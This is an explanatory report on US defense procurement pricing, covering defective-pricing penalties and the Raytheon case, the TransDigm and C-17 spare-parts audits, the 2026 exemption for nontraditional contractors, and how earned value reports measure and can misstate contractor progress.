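X − p × m × X = X × (1 − pm)

The gain from cheating is positive as long as p, the chance of being caught, is below 1/m. The table applies this to the $0.924 million overcharge, leaving out interest.

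| Remedy | Contractor repays | m | Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | $0.924 million | 1 | 100% |
| Refund plus the TINA penalty | $1.848 million | 2 | 50% |
| Triple damages under the False Claims Act | $2.772 million | 3 | 33% |

"Caught" here means that the government selects the contract for audit, the auditor finds the missing data, and the government proves its case. If each step had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be one in eight, so cheating would lose money on average only if the contractor had to repay more than eight times the overcharge. This calculation leaves out legal costs, criminal charges and the risk of losing future contracts, all of which could matter more to a large company than the repayment. It also applies only to deliberate overcharging. Muskopf says that in more than 30 years she found fraud to be the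 exception in these cases.

Until 1985 the law required only a refund, and interest began only if the contractor failed to pay within 30 days of a demand. A contractor that overcharged could therefore use the money interest-free in the meantime. Congress then added interest from the date of the overpayment, and a penalty equal to the overpayment if the contractor knew that its data were defective. At an assumed rate of 7 percent, compounded daily, four years' interest on $0.924 million is about $0.3 million. This interest compensates for the delay without penalizing the contractor, so m stays at about 1 after adjusting for the delay.

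Contracting officers rarely charged either the interest or the penalty. In 1993, GAO found that they hadn't charged interest as the regulations required in 7 of the 10 cases where it applied. It found no case where they had charged the penalty, and neither the department nor its Inspector General's staff knew of one. Officials regarded knowingly submitting bad data as much the same as fraud, and the Justice Department handled fraud cases. In practice, the government hardly used the remedy in the middle row of the table. It either asked for its money back or treated the case as fraud, where it would need to prove what the contractor knew.

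The refunds were also smaller than auditors recommended. In fiscal years 1988 to 1992, contracting officers upheld $846 million of the $1.84 billion that auditors had questioned, or 46 percent. In fiscal year 1992, they upheld 40 percent. These figures were unreliable. When GAO checked a selection of cases against the original documents, it found that officers had upheld 29 percent, while the department's tracking system showed 40 percent for the same cases.

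Some of the money that auditors recommended recovering was never owed. In a Navy purchase of training equipment, auditors recommended a $5.3 million reduction based on what the contractor knew when it signed the certificate, about three weeks after the parties agreed on the price. The contracting officer concluded that the contractor had received the data during those three weeks and rejected the finding. DCAA cut its own recommendations by $169 million when it reviewed its reports in 1992. The Inspector General had earlier reviewed 121 audits and judged the amounts that contracting officers upheld to be reasonable.

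In other cases, officers agreed with the auditors but settled for less. One found that a contractor owed the full $1.3 million for failing to disclose its actual labor hours on similar contracts, then settled for $875,000, about 67 cents per dollar overcharged, to avoid years of litigation. A contractor that repays less than it overcharged comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught.

The department told GAO that it would instruct officers to charge interest and would review its guidance on penalties. GAO later recorded that the department had done both, though nobody had established the results. GAO dropped a separate recommendation to improve the tracking system because defective pricing had "declined significantly". Contractors may have become more careful, or auditors may have found less defective pricing because they were looking for it less.

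### Raytheon in 2024

The Justice Department has used the stronger remedies when it could show that a company acted knowingly. In October 2024 Raytheon admitted that its employees had given the Defense Department false information in negotiations over two contracts for a foreign partner, one for Patriot missile systems and one to operate and maintain a radar. The schemes, which ran from 2012 to 2013 and from 2017 to 2018, led the government to overpay by more than $111 million, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*.

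Raytheon agreed to pay $111.2 million in compensation and a criminal penalty of $146.8 million, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for three years. The total is about 2.3 times the overcharge, so a contractor facing the same terms would expect to lose money by cheating only if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 43 percent. Raytheon would have paid more without a 25 percent reduction for cooperating and changing its practices.

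The company also paid $428 million to settle False Claims Act claims that it had knowingly withheld truthful cost data on numerous contracts between 2009 and 2020. The settlement also covered some double billing. The Justice Department agreed to credit the $111.2 million compensation toward the restitution in the civil case, so the two sums overlap. Counting the compensation once, Raytheon paid about $575 million over defective pricing and double billing. The rest of the $950 million headline figure was for bribery in Qatar and related export violations.

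DCAA staff helped with the investigation, and the settlement resolved a lawsuit by Karen Atesoglu, a former Raytheon employee. She received $4.2 million under the part of the False Claims Act that lets private individuals sue for the government and keep a share of what it recovers. An employee can know that a colleague deliberately left out a quotation, which an auditor would struggle to establish from the files alone.

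### How often anyone looks

Defective pricing audits were common in the early 1990s. The department closed roughly 870 audit reports in fiscal year 1991, an estimate based on GAO's statement that the 87 it selected were about a tenth of the total. In March 1993 about 900 more were open, with $1.8 billion at stake. A group of 116 contractors accounted for 86 percent of the $3.7 billion in defective pricing that DCAA reported for fiscal years 1987 to 1991. Estimating the chance that a contract was audited would also require the number of contracts that auditors could have chosen.

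A later GAO review found that raising the threshold for certified data in 2018 halved the number of Defense Department and NASA contracts that required it, and that very few contracts required it. Raising the threshold to $10 million will reduce the number again, although auditors could examine a larger share of the remaining contracts.

Few officials now have experience with these claims. Muskopf, writing when the threshold was $2 million, said that most of the Defense Department's contracting officers would never handle one and that the rest would probably see one or two in a career. The officers GAO studied took more than a year to settle about half of their cases, and the Inspector General's staff told GAO that buying offices often gave new purchases priority over old audits. When Muskopf wrote, the department was trying out a dedicated team at DCMA to take over cases from the buying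 offices. Such a team might settle them faster.

### Missing files

The government also needs its own records. In a Navy case from GAO's 1993 review, auditors recommended a $5.1 million reduction, mainly because a contractor had not disclosed a subcontractor's updated proposal. The contractor produced its negotiator's notebook, which showed that the two sides had discussed the new figures. The Navy had no records to counter the notebook and gave up a significant part of the claim.

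The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Effectiveness in Negotiating Fair and Reasonable Prices* (2025) suggests that this weakness persists. Evaluators examined 11 contract awards and changes worth $5.6 billion for military aid to Ukraine. In 6 of them, the contracting officers had not kept all the certified data they were supposed to have used, leaving $847.6 million of the prices unsupported. One Army contract accounted for $633.1 million of this.

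In three of the six cases, the officers who had negotiated the price were no longer in those jobs, and their successors couldn't produce the data. A Navy officer said the command had deleted older files when it changed computer systems. An Army officer had looked at the data on the contractor's system and thought this was enough. Contractors had made much the same argument in the 1960s.

The Army and the Navy disputed the findings. The Army replied that its files contained certificates and negotiation memoranda, and the Inspector General answered that these were not the underlying data. The Navy said it had kept paper files and invited the evaluators to inspect them. The evaluators had asked for electronic copies and never received the data. They chose large contracts deliberately instead of sampling at random, so the share of missing files can't be applied to the other 2,963 awards and changes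 for Ukraine. A missing file makes a refund harder to win, because the government may be unable to prove what the contractor disclosed and what its own negotiators relied on, but it doesn't show that the price was too high.

### Does certification lower prices?

Refunds show only what the government recovers after an overcharge. The law might save more by making contractors honest in the first place. The best evidence on this comes from comparing contracts just above the law's dollar threshold with contracts just below it. These contracts should otherwise be alike, so a sudden change at the threshold is probably an effect of the rule. Nathan (2024) used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, in *Show Your Hand*.

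An earlier version of the study, *Accounting Disclosure Requirements in Procurement Contracting*, reports that contracts above the threshold attracted more competition, were renegotiated less often, had fewer cost overruns and relied less on cost-plus pricing. None of these outcomes is the price, so they only indirectly support the claim that certification lowers prices.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from certified data. Above the threshold, officials must either obtain the data or expect more than one bid, and some may have looked for more bidders to avoid the paperwork. That would be a benefit of the law, but it would not help a buyer with only one possible supplier. The comparison would also be misleading if officials or suppliers had adjusted the size of contracts to stay under the threshold. No threshold in force when Nathan published was above $2 million, so his results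 may not apply to contracts near $10 million.

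## Purchases that escape certification: small orders, commercial items and spare parts

TINA has several exceptions, and a supplier that qualifies for one can withhold its cost data even if no other company makes the product. Auditors have studied the results most closely for military aircraft spare parts, which the Defense Department buys in small lots, often from the only manufacturer.

### Ways around the certificate

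The simplest exception is for small purchases. A new defense contract below $10 million needs no certificate, and the FAR forbids officials to ask for one on purchases up to the simplified acquisition threshold, which rose from $150,000 to $250,000 in 2018. For these purchases, an official can accept a price based on personal knowledge of the product or on "any other reasonable basis".

Contracts of any size are exempt from certification if at least two companies compete for them independently, if a law or regulation sets the price, or if the product counts as commercial. An agency can also waive the requirement. It used to have to show that it couldn't reasonably get the product without the waiver, that it could judge the price without certified data, and that the waiver had demonstrated benefits. Since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, any one of these is enough, according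 to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019). A sole supplier may therefore qualify for a waiver by refusing to certify, because the agency can't buy the part from anyone else.

In all these cases, a contracting officer can still request uncertified cost data. These may include the same quotations and labor records as certified data, along with the judgements behind the company's estimate, but the company doesn't certify that the data are accurate or complete. So a company that leaves something out owes no refund under TINA.

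The rules also discourage officers from asking for cost data. The FAR lists six other ways to judge a price, such as looking up earlier prices or catalogs, and tells officers to turn to uncertified cost data only when nothing else settles the question. That order makes sense for goods with a market, since checking a price list is much quicker than analyzing a factory's costs. But when a part has only one maker, several of the other methods just compare the maker's price with its own earlier prices or catalog.

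### Commercial parts without commercial customers

The FAR's definition of a commercial item (current rules say commercial product or commercial service) covers things that people or private organizations customarily use for nongovernmental purposes. The seller must have sold, leased or licensed the item to the public, or offered to. The definition also covers items that evolved from commercial ones and modified versions of commercial items.

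The exemption works well for a part that airlines buy in large numbers, because the airlines have already bargained over its price. But officials have also accepted parts as commercial when no private customer had bought them. In 2016 the Inspector General's auditors found that an officer had done this for engine parts from CFM International, on a contract worth up to $1 billion. A year earlier they had found no evidence of commercial sales of the fuel systems that the department bought as commercial items from Robertson Fuel Systems. In a 1998 case, Sundstrand, an aerospace manufacturer, refused to negotiate the catalog prices of its sole-source parts, though no competitor had tested those prices, and cut off the government's access to its cost records.

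Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018, a contract that treated a part as commercial can be the basis for treating it as commercial in later contracts.

Companies have a reason to want their parts classed as commercial, because commercial parts are exempt from certification however large the order. Of the 47 TransDigm parts in the 2019 review, contracting officers had classed 4 as commercial, and the company argued that another 32 should be. If officials had agreed, 36 of the 47 would have been exempt.

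### The first TransDigm review

TransDigm grows by buying companies that make specialized aircraft parts. It estimated in 2017 that 80 percent of its sales came from products that nobody else supplied. Three members of Congress complained about its prices that year, and the Inspector General's auditors then chose 47 parts to examine. The Army and the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys most of the military's spare parts, had ordered these parts between January 2015 and January 2017 on 113 contracts worth $29.7 million.

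For each part, the auditors examined one contract to see how the contracting officer had justified the price. They picked mostly small contracts because these have the loosest rules. Of the 47 contracts, 32 were below the simplified acquisition threshold and only 2 were above the TINA threshold, then $750,000. One of those 2 was exempt as a commercial purchase. The sample was not random, so its results can't be projected onto the company's other defense contracts.

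The auditors then obtained TransDigm's cost records, added a profit of 15 percent and counted anything above that as excess profit. They found excess profit on 46 of the 47 parts. The department had paid $26.2 million for those 46, of which $16.1 million was excess. Profits on them ranged from 17 to 4,451 percent of cost.

TransDigm refused 15 of the contracting officers' 16 requests for cost data, saying that the data were proprietary, that the order was too small to require them or that company policy forbade a cost breakdown. Three more officers told the auditors that they hadn't asked because TransDigm always refused. TransDigm was the only maker of 39 of the parts, so an officer who got no data could either pay the company's price or go without. Officers recorded that they had paid the best price obtainable for eight parts, and at least five of them said the need was urgent.

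Headquarters knew almost nothing about these refusals. A 2007 memorandum had required buying offices to report exclusive distributors that withheld cost data on urgent orders. DLA officials told the auditors they had never heard of it, and the pricing office that issued it had received no reports. In March 2019 the department ordered its buying offices to report every award to a company that had refused to provide data.

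### How one inflated price justifies the next

For 34 of the 47 parts, the buyer judged the price by comparing it with what the department had paid before. The auditors describe one part, its name redacted, that DLA first bought in 2007. By 2017 its price had risen by 491 percent to $7,325, while the relevant producer price index rose by 15.9 percent. In 2015 the contracting officer looked up the previous price, $4,135 in 2012, talked TransDigm down from its opening offer and recorded a saving of $53,125. The auditors calculated that TransDigm earned $141,749 in excess profit on that order. Because the officer had declared the price fair and reasonable, the next officer could use it as a starting point.

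Defense rules let an officer rely on the previous price as long as it hasn't risen by more than 25 percent within a year. A price could triple in five years without failing this test:

1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05

The auditors also thought that 29 of the 34 parts had been overpriced from the first purchase. That finding is less certain, because they compared old prices with TransDigm's costs in 2015 and 2016. If the company had since learned to make a part more cheaply, its first price may have been reasonable.

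In September 2018 DLA signed a ten-year contract with AeroControlex, a TransDigm subsidiary. A team from the Air Force, DCAA and DCMA reviewed it and concluded that the department would pay $119.3 million for 100 parts that should cost $28.3 million. DLA had settled prices only for the first three years, and the team feared that those prices would become the baseline for the rest. The team estimated costs with a statistical model because AeroControlex would not disclose its costs or even which parts it made and which it bought. Under the model, the company would lose 95 percent on one part and make 9,426 percent on another, so the estimates were probably far off for some parts. The total is more credible because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

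### The second review

In June 2019 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform asked the DoD Office of Inspector General to look at TransDigm again, and specified contracts mostly just below the dollar limits of the time, such as those worth $600,000 to $750,000. The resulting *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) covered 153 DLA contracts for 107 parts, worth $38.3 million. The sample had no contracts above the TINA threshold for comparison, so it can show that TransDigm's prices were high on these contracts but not that the threshold was the reason.

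TransDigm gave the auditors cost data for every part except one that it hadn't yet delivered. The auditors found at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 of the remaining 106 parts, a little over half of what the department had paid.

DLA's officers had asked for cost data on 26 of the parts and received them for two. By the auditors' standard, they overpaid for those two as well, with excess profit of 33 percent of cost on one and 202 percent on the other. The officers had received less detailed data than the auditors later did. Two parts are too few to tell whether the officers overpaid because the data lacked detail or because they had no other supplier, but the case suggests that obtaining some uncertified data isn't enough.

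More than 95 percent of the contracts that TransDigm won between January 2017 and June 2019 were below the TINA threshold, but the threshold excluded a much smaller share of the money. Of the company's 5,113 contracts, worth $568.6 million, the 90 above $750,000 accounted for 53 percent of the total value. At most 25 of those 90 could still need a certificate under today's $10 million threshold, because with any more, the 90 would be worth more than their actual total of $300.4 million. More than 99 percent of TransDigm's contracts would therefore now be exempt on size alone.

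The department made the problem worse by buying the same parts repeatedly in separate orders. It bought 35 of the 107 parts on at least four contracts each in a single year. In 2017 DLA placed five orders with Aero Fluid Products, a TransDigm company, for a total of 270 units of one part, at a cost of $1.2 million. A single order for all 270 would have exceeded the threshold at the time and required certified data, unless another exception applied. The auditors recommended combining orders, which could also bring quantity discounts, but TransDigm had sometimes declined larger contracts, partly because the number of parts was often undefined. The threshold has since been raised, which removes much of the legal advantage of combining orders. The audit lists six parts that Aero Fluid sold to DLA on four or more contracts each in 2017, and even a single contract for all of them would have come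 to only $4 million.

### TransDigm's defense and the 15 percent yardstick

The 15 percent profit benchmark is the easiest part of the reviews to criticize. The FAR caps profit at 15 percent of estimated cost on research contracts that repay the contractor's costs, but it sets no limit for fixed-price contracts, which made up the entire 2019 sample. Companies absorb their own overruns on fixed-price contracts, so they would normally expect a higher profit. The auditors checked the benchmark against eight DLA contracts on which companies had certified their costs for the same class of parts, and the average profit was 13.9 percent. Eight contracts are not many, but they are comparable purchases. In 2021 the auditors wrote that they did not recommend 15 percent as a ceiling, and they agreed with TransDigm that a bid with a higher profit can be the better deal.

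The overall result doesn't depend much on the exact profit rate the auditors allowed. In the 2019 review, the costs behind the $26.2 million of purchases were about $8.8 million, so allowing a 50 percent profit would still have left an excess of about $13 million.

TransDigm also objected to how the auditors measured profit. In the cost data for the second audit, it calculated profit as a share of the selling price, while the auditors calculated it as a share of cost. The auditors used the example of a part that costs $70 to make and sells for $1,000:

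$930 ÷ $70 ≈ 1,329 percent of cost

$930 ÷ $1,000 = 93 percent of the selling price

Both measures are legitimate. Percentages in the thousands make the profits sound more outlandish, but the excess in dollars is the same under either measure.

A more substantial disagreement is about which costs to count. The auditors left out interest and taxes, which the FAR doesn't allow contractors to charge when the government prices a contract from its costs. They accepted that a company may cover such expenses in a fixed price. TransDigm borrows heavily to buy other companies, and defense pricing officials calculated that its debts exceeded its assets. What it pays for a parts maker presumably reflects the profits it expects from the parts. If interest on the purchase counted as a cost of the parts, paying too much for a company would justify charging more for its products.

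TransDigm told the auditors that it sets prices by what commercial and government customers are willing to pay, not by cost, and that its managers don't know the profit on an individual part. Its net profit averaged 15.9 percent of sales from 2016 to 2020, within the 8 to 22 percent that it considered normal for the industry. That average covers the whole company after interest and taxes, and direct sales to the US government were only about 6 percent of its defense business, so it shows little about the profit on parts sold to DLA. Evidence on comparable commercial prices is scarce. The team that reviewed the AeroControlex contract struggled to find similar parts on the open market, and in the one example that the auditors describe, the commercial part was far cheaper.

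TransDigm's best argument is that parts makers accept low profits when they compete to have their products designed into a new aircraft. The winner often becomes the only supplier and recovers its research costs from replacement parts over the following decades. If the department benefited from low prices at the start, some of the later profit is a delayed payment for development. This explains high prices in general better than it explains increases after TransDigm buys a company, since the new owner didn't do the original development. Of the 46 parts with enough price history, 44 cost more on the first order after TransDigm took over, and for 31 of those the price had risen faster than before.

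However, the auditors exaggerated some of these increases by dividing the total increase by the number of years instead of compounding. By their calculation, the price of a quick disconnect coupling rose by 19 percent a year before TransDigm bought its maker and 220 percent a year over the 26 years to 2017. Compounded, the rates are about 14 and 17 percent. The coupling still cost 58 times as much in 2017 as in 1991, but its price had been rising almost as quickly before TransDigm owned it.

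### Refunds the government can only ask for

Neither review accused TransDigm of breaking the purchasing rules, which allowed it to refuse the requests it turned down. The auditors also concluded that the contracting officers followed the rules when they accepted the prices.

Without certified data, the department had no defective pricing claim, so it could only request a refund. In January 2019 DLA requested about $15.9 million from TransDigm's subsidiaries, and the Army planned to request about $200,000 more. TransDigm agreed that May to repay $16.1 million. After the 2021 audit, DLA said it would request another refund.

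The department's former pricing director thought only Congress could solve the problem. He told the auditors that value-based pricing was "no more than an industrial code word for unfettered price gouging" and suggested reviving some form of a 1934 law that had capped profits on military aircraft and ships. Congress adopted neither of the two milder proposals the department sent it for fiscal year 2021, one of which would have required companies to submit uncertified cost data when their pricing data were not enough to judge a price.

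Other suppliers besides TransDigm have charged high prices. The Inspector General's office issued 32 reports on spare-parts pricing between 1998 and 2015, and in 20 of them it found that the department had not received fair prices. Auditors tend to look where someone has complained, so these reports probably overstate how common the problem is. Auditors have also found sole suppliers that charged reasonable prices. In 2017 they judged the prices of 17 Rolls-Royce engine parts worth $55.3 million to be fair, although Rolls-Royce was the only source and the parts were not commercial.

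### The C-17's soap dispensers

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of C-17 Spare Parts Pricing* (2024) began with a tip to the office's hotline about the price of a lavatory soap dispenser on the C-17 transport plane. Here the government paid the high prices indirectly. Boeing buys the plane's spare parts under a long-term support contract and the Air Force reimburses it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *IG Spanks Boeing and USAF Over Wasteful Spare Parts*. Reimbursement gives a buyer little reason to look for a cheaper supplier.

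Auditors examined 46 parts that Boeing had bought from 2018 to 2022. They treated a price as unreasonable if it was at least 25 percent above a list price, so their results aren't comparable with the TransDigm figures, which are based on cost. Nine parts were reasonably priced and 12 were too expensive. Copp and Koenig (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Pentagon audit says Boeing cleaned up on Air Force parts* that the soap dispensers had a markup of 8,000 percent. Meeting a military specification can legitimately make a part more expensive, but it probably doesn't justify that markup on a soap dispenser.

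Popular Science's *Boeing allegedly overcharged the military 8,000% for airplane soap dispensers* reports that the Air Force paid $992,856 too much for the 12 overpriced parts. That is about 2 percent of what it spent on the 46 parts in the sample. The auditors couldn't judge the prices of 25 of the parts, which cost $22.2 million, nearly half of the total. Senator Charles Grassley pointed out in a letter to the department that the sample came from a pool of at least 6,194 parts costing $490.7 million, and argued that the full overpayment was likely to be much larger.

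Missing evidence limited both the audit of C-17 parts and the DoD Inspector General's evaluation of Ukraine contracts. For many C-17 parts, the auditors had no adequate price for comparison. In the Ukraine evaluation, the department couldn't produce certified data it should have kept.

### A new exemption for nontraditional contractors

Section 1826 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 added an exception that, unlike those described so far, depends on the supplier rather than the purchase. It frees "nontraditional defense contractors" from certifying cost data, from the FAR's principles on which costs the government will pay, and from requirements for business systems such as accounting. The exemption is mandatory and has no dollar limit, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor*, though the Defense Department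 still has to write the detailed rules. The department can set the exemption aside only if the head of the buying office decides to and Congress is notified, so Crowell & Moring expects this to be rare.

The definition of a nontraditional defense contractor extends well beyond start-ups. According to RSM's *When nontraditional becomes strategic*, a company qualifies if it has not worked on a defense contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards in the year before the government invites offers. A company can therefore qualify even if it has sold to the government for decades. The same act raised the threshold for full coverage by those standards to $100 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026), which should allow more companies to qualify. Federal News Network, as summarized in PubK's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades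 of Cost Rules*, reported that the exemption could affect more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base. *A Field Guide to NDC Status* (Major and Turner, 2026) reports that even some of the largest established defense firms qualify.

Supporters of the exemption want more companies to sell to the military. BRG's *New Year, New Rules for Department of War Contractors* expects software, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity firms to benefit most, because they could take defense work without building expensive accounting systems or hiring staff to certify prices. Certification is a burden for companies that mainly serve private customers. TransDigm's subsidiaries, for instance, told auditors that their commercial accounting systems don't record costs consistently for each part, which made it hard to compile data during a negotiation. If the exemption brings in enough new bidders, competition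 could lower prices more than certified data would have.

BRG also says that companies without the exemption, which still have to comply with TINA and the accounting rules, may be at a disadvantage when they bid against exempt rivals. It warns that later elections could change the rules as well. A company that goes without a compliant accounting system might therefore need one later. Dan Ramish, in an interview for Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), said the department would need new and probably much simpler rules to replace the old ones.

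The spare-parts audits suggest a more serious objection, which is that the definition depends on a company's accounting status and ignores whether it has competitors. Because of the older exceptions, the change to certification mainly affects large, noncommercial contracts without competition. A new company might win a competition to design a drone, become the only firm able to build it, and then negotiate a $200 million production contract without certifying its costs.

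## How an earned value report is built and where judgement enters

In the early 1960s, defense contractors typically reported their actual spending next to their planned spending. Abba (1997), in *Earned Value Management*, wrote that these "spend plans" had no objective relationship to the work the contractors had done. GAO's *What EVM Is* gives the example of a contractor that agrees to lay 4 miles of railroad track in 4 weeks for $4 million. After 3 weeks it has spent only $2 million, which looks like a saving, but it has laid only 1 mile. At that rate the track will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks.

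Earned value fills this gap by adding a third number, the budgeted cost of the work completed so far. Christensen (1998) points out in *The Costs and Benefits of the Earned Value Management Process* that accountants already adjusted budgets to match a factory's actual output. Earned value added a date for each piece of work, so managers could see delays as well as overruns.

### Where the method came from

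The Navy made an earlier attempt with PERT/Cost, which added costs to PERT, the scheduling method it had developed for the Polaris missile. Contractors updated their estimates frequently and had what Morin (2016), in *How It All Began*, calls "the ultimate flexible baseline". Each month they could adjust it until the money already spent plus the estimated cost of the remaining work equalled the original budget, which hid an overrun until the money ran out.

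Morin credits Ernest Fitzgerald with the alternative. Fitzgerald was an industrial engineer whose consulting firm worked for the Air Force on the Minuteman missile. His method fixed the value of each piece of work in advance, and the contractor earned that value by doing the work. The contractor could revise the baseline only when specific work was added or removed.

Contractors had long argued that their own systems were the best available, and they resisted a government-designed one. The Air Force therefore wrote criteria that any good system should meet and audited each company's system against them. Morin dates the first set, 11 criteria with a checklist of 57 items, to 1965, while Abba dates the Air Force's criteria for Minuteman to 1963. By August 1966 the Air Force had expanded the set to 35 criteria.

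On December 22, 1967, the Defense Department extended the approach to all the military services in Instruction 7000.2. Abba says the instruction introduced the 35 criteria, but Morin says it only required contractors to meet them and left the details to a separate guide. The department didn't publish a settled version of that guide until January 1972. Morin's account is more detailed and would help explain why contracts with the new requirement didn't appear until the early 1970s.

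According to Shepherd's *Effective earned value management* (2010), the official aims of the criteria were to have contractors control cost and schedule effectively and to give the government timely data that it could audit. Morin thinks their main purpose was to improve forecasts of final cost, which were notoriously inaccurate. The criteria survive as the 32 guidelines of an industry standard, EIA-748.

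### From work packages to a baseline

Suppose a company is developing a radar under a cost-reimbursement contract. It first divides the job into products such as the antenna, the transmitter and the software. Where part of the company is responsible for one of these products, the company sets up a control account under a named manager.

The manager then divides the account into work packages, detailed tasks that typically last four to six weeks, according to GAO's *EVM Process*. Shepherd compares a work package to a small contract, with a defined job, a budget and a charge number that the company opens when the work starts and closes when it ends. Large projects can have more than 100,000 packages (Christensen, 1999, *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*), so contractors plan only the near-term work in detail. They hold later work in larger planning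 packages and divide these up as the work approaches.

Next, the company schedules the packages and gives each one a budget. Adding up these budgets month by month produces the performance measurement baseline, which shows how much work the company plans to have completed by each date. The total, called the budget at completion, excludes the company's fee and its management reserve, which is held back for unforeseen work and is typically 5 to 10 percent.

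Much of the judgement enters before any work starts, when the company decides how much budget each work package gets and when the work should happen. Later reports measure progress only against that plan. For the first flight of its Space Launch System rocket, NASA committed to a cost of $9.7 billion and a date of November 2018, but its contractors' baselines followed an internal goal of December 2017. GAO found that the reports therefore gave little insight into whether NASA would meet its commitment.

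### One month's report

Every month the company updates its running totals of earned value, actual cost and planned value. Actual cost comes from the accounting system, and planned value is the budget for the work scheduled so far. The company has to record each cost in the same period as the work it paid for, or comparing earned value with actual cost will be misleading.

Suppose the radar has a budget at completion of $100 million. The company had planned to complete $40 million of work by now. It has completed $32 million and spent $40 million. The cost performance index (CPI) and schedule performance index (SPI) are:

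CPI = earned value ÷ actual cost = 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80

SPI = earned value ÷ planned value = 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80

The company has completed 80 cents' worth of planned work for each dollar spent, and 80 percent of the work it planned to do by this date. Comparing spending with the spend plan would show no problem, because the company has spent exactly the $40 million it planned.

An analyst can forecast the final cost by adding the money already spent to the budget for the remaining work, divided by the CPI:

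40 + (100 − 32) ÷ 0.80 = $125 million

A more pessimistic forecast divides by both indices, because programs that fall behind often spend extra money to catch up:

40 + (100 − 32) ÷ (0.80 × 0.80) = $146.25 million

When both indices are below 1, DCMA's analysts use the two results as optimistic and pessimistic bounds. DCMA's *Earned Value Management System (EVMS) Program Analysis Pamphlet (PAP)* (2012) says the formulas are most accurate when the work is between 15 and 95 percent complete. Anyone who uses them assumes that the baseline is as realistic for the remaining work as for the finished work, and that the contractor's efficiency will stay the same. Research on completed defense contracts broadly supports using past efficiency as a guide.

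The SPI is harder to interpret because it measures lateness in dollars instead of days. The $8 million of late work could be holding up everything else, or it could consist of tasks that can wait. The index also rises back toward 1.0 near the end of a late project. Once the company has finished all the work, earned value and planned value both equal $100 million, so the SPI is 1.0 even if the radar is three years late.

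Christensen (1999) applied the formulas to the A-12, a Navy aircraft program that the Secretary of Defense cancelled in January 1991. The contractors had planned to complete $2.08 billion of work by April 1990. They had spent $1.95 billion by then, which seemed slightly under plan, but they had completed only $1.49 billion of work. The formulas gave a final cost of between $5.3 billion and $6.6 billion, against a budget of about $4 billion.

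These forecasts are only as good as the earned value figure. If the radar work that the company credited at $32 million is really worth $28 million, the CPI is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, and the forecast becomes:

40 + (100 − 28) ÷ 0.70 ≈ $143 million

The forecast using both indices rises to about $187 million. A $4 million error in measuring progress therefore hid about $18 million of the expected final cost, or about $41 million on the pessimistic forecast. The first formula simplifies to the budget at completion divided by the CPI, so the forecast is inversely proportional to the CPI.

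### Rules for crediting progress

Before starting a work package, the company chooses a rule for crediting progress. The table lists the common rules and what each leaves to judgement.

| Rule | How the company earns the package's budget | What is left to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | All of it on completion | Whether the work is finished |
| 50/50 | Half at the start, half on completion | Whether the work has started or finished |
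| Weighted milestones | A set share at each milestone | The size of each share, and whether the work meets the milestone |
| Physical measurement | In proportion to units finished, such as feet of cable | Very little, if the units are alike |
| Percent complete | In proportion to the estimated share of work done | The estimate, unless it rests on a count |
| Apportioned effort | In step with a related package, such as inspection with pipefitting | Whatever is left to opinion in the related package |
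| Level of effort | Automatically, as time passes | Nothing, because nobody measures progress |

The 0/100 rule is the hardest to abuse, but it suits only packages that start and finish within one reporting period. A six-month task measured this way would look late for five months even if it was going well. The company could use 0/100 everywhere by splitting its work into tiny packages, but that would create much more paperwork.

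The 50/50 rule is easier to exploit. If the company starts $8 million of packages in the last days of the month, it gets $4 million of credit for work it has barely begun, which raises the radar's earned value from $28 million to $32 million. GAO says this kind of rule is for packages that start and end within two reporting periods, so the extra credit should soon disappear unless the company keeps starting new packages early.

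Percent complete leaves more room for opinion than the other rules for measuring progress. GAO says that the percentage should rest on objective, quantifiable work. If 40 of 100 software modules have passed their tests, anyone can repeat the count, although the remaining 60 may be the difficult ones. Milestones rely less on opinion, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. GAO's examples of objective measures include reviews "successfully completed" and software "coded satisfactorily".

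Level of effort covers work with no definable product, such as program management. The company earns the budget as the months pass, so this work can never appear late. If $10 million of the radar's planned $40 million was level of effort, the company earned that $10 million automatically and earned only $22 million of the $30 million planned for measurable work. The SPI for the measurable work is then 0.73, compared with 0.80 overall. GAO says that a program with more than 15 percent of its budget in this category deserves scrutiny, but it doesn't treat the figure as a strict limit, because some work has no better measure.

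A prime contractor may also measure a subcontractor's progress by the share of the subcontract's expected cost that the subcontractor has spent. Malone (2019), in *A Program Managers Guide*, warns that this may show only how fast the subcontractor is using its budget. Suppose a subcontractor has a budget of $10 million, expects to spend exactly that, and has spent $5 million so far. The prime contractor credits 50 percent of the budget, and the CPI is exactly 1.0 however little work the subcontractor has done. If the subcontractor admitted that it would need $12.5 million, the CPI would drop to 0.80, because under this method the CPI is just the budget divided by the subcontractor's own forecast of the total cost.

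### Five ways to flatter the report

Suppose the company has actually completed $28 million of work on the radar at a cost of $40 million. The table shows how five methods would change its report, in millions of dollars.

| What the company does | Earned value | Actual cost | Budget at completion | CPI | CPI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports accurately | 28 | 40 | 100 | 0.70 | 143 |
| Credits $4 million of work it hasn't done | 32 | 40 | 100 | 0.80 | 125 |
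| Gives early work $4 million of budget that later work needs | 32 | 40 | 100 | 0.80 | 125 |
| Charges $5 million of cost to another contract | 28 | 35 | 100 | 0.80 | 125 |
| Adds $4 million of reserve to finished work | 32 | 40 | 104 | 0.80 | 130 |
| Resets the baseline | 40 | 40 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |

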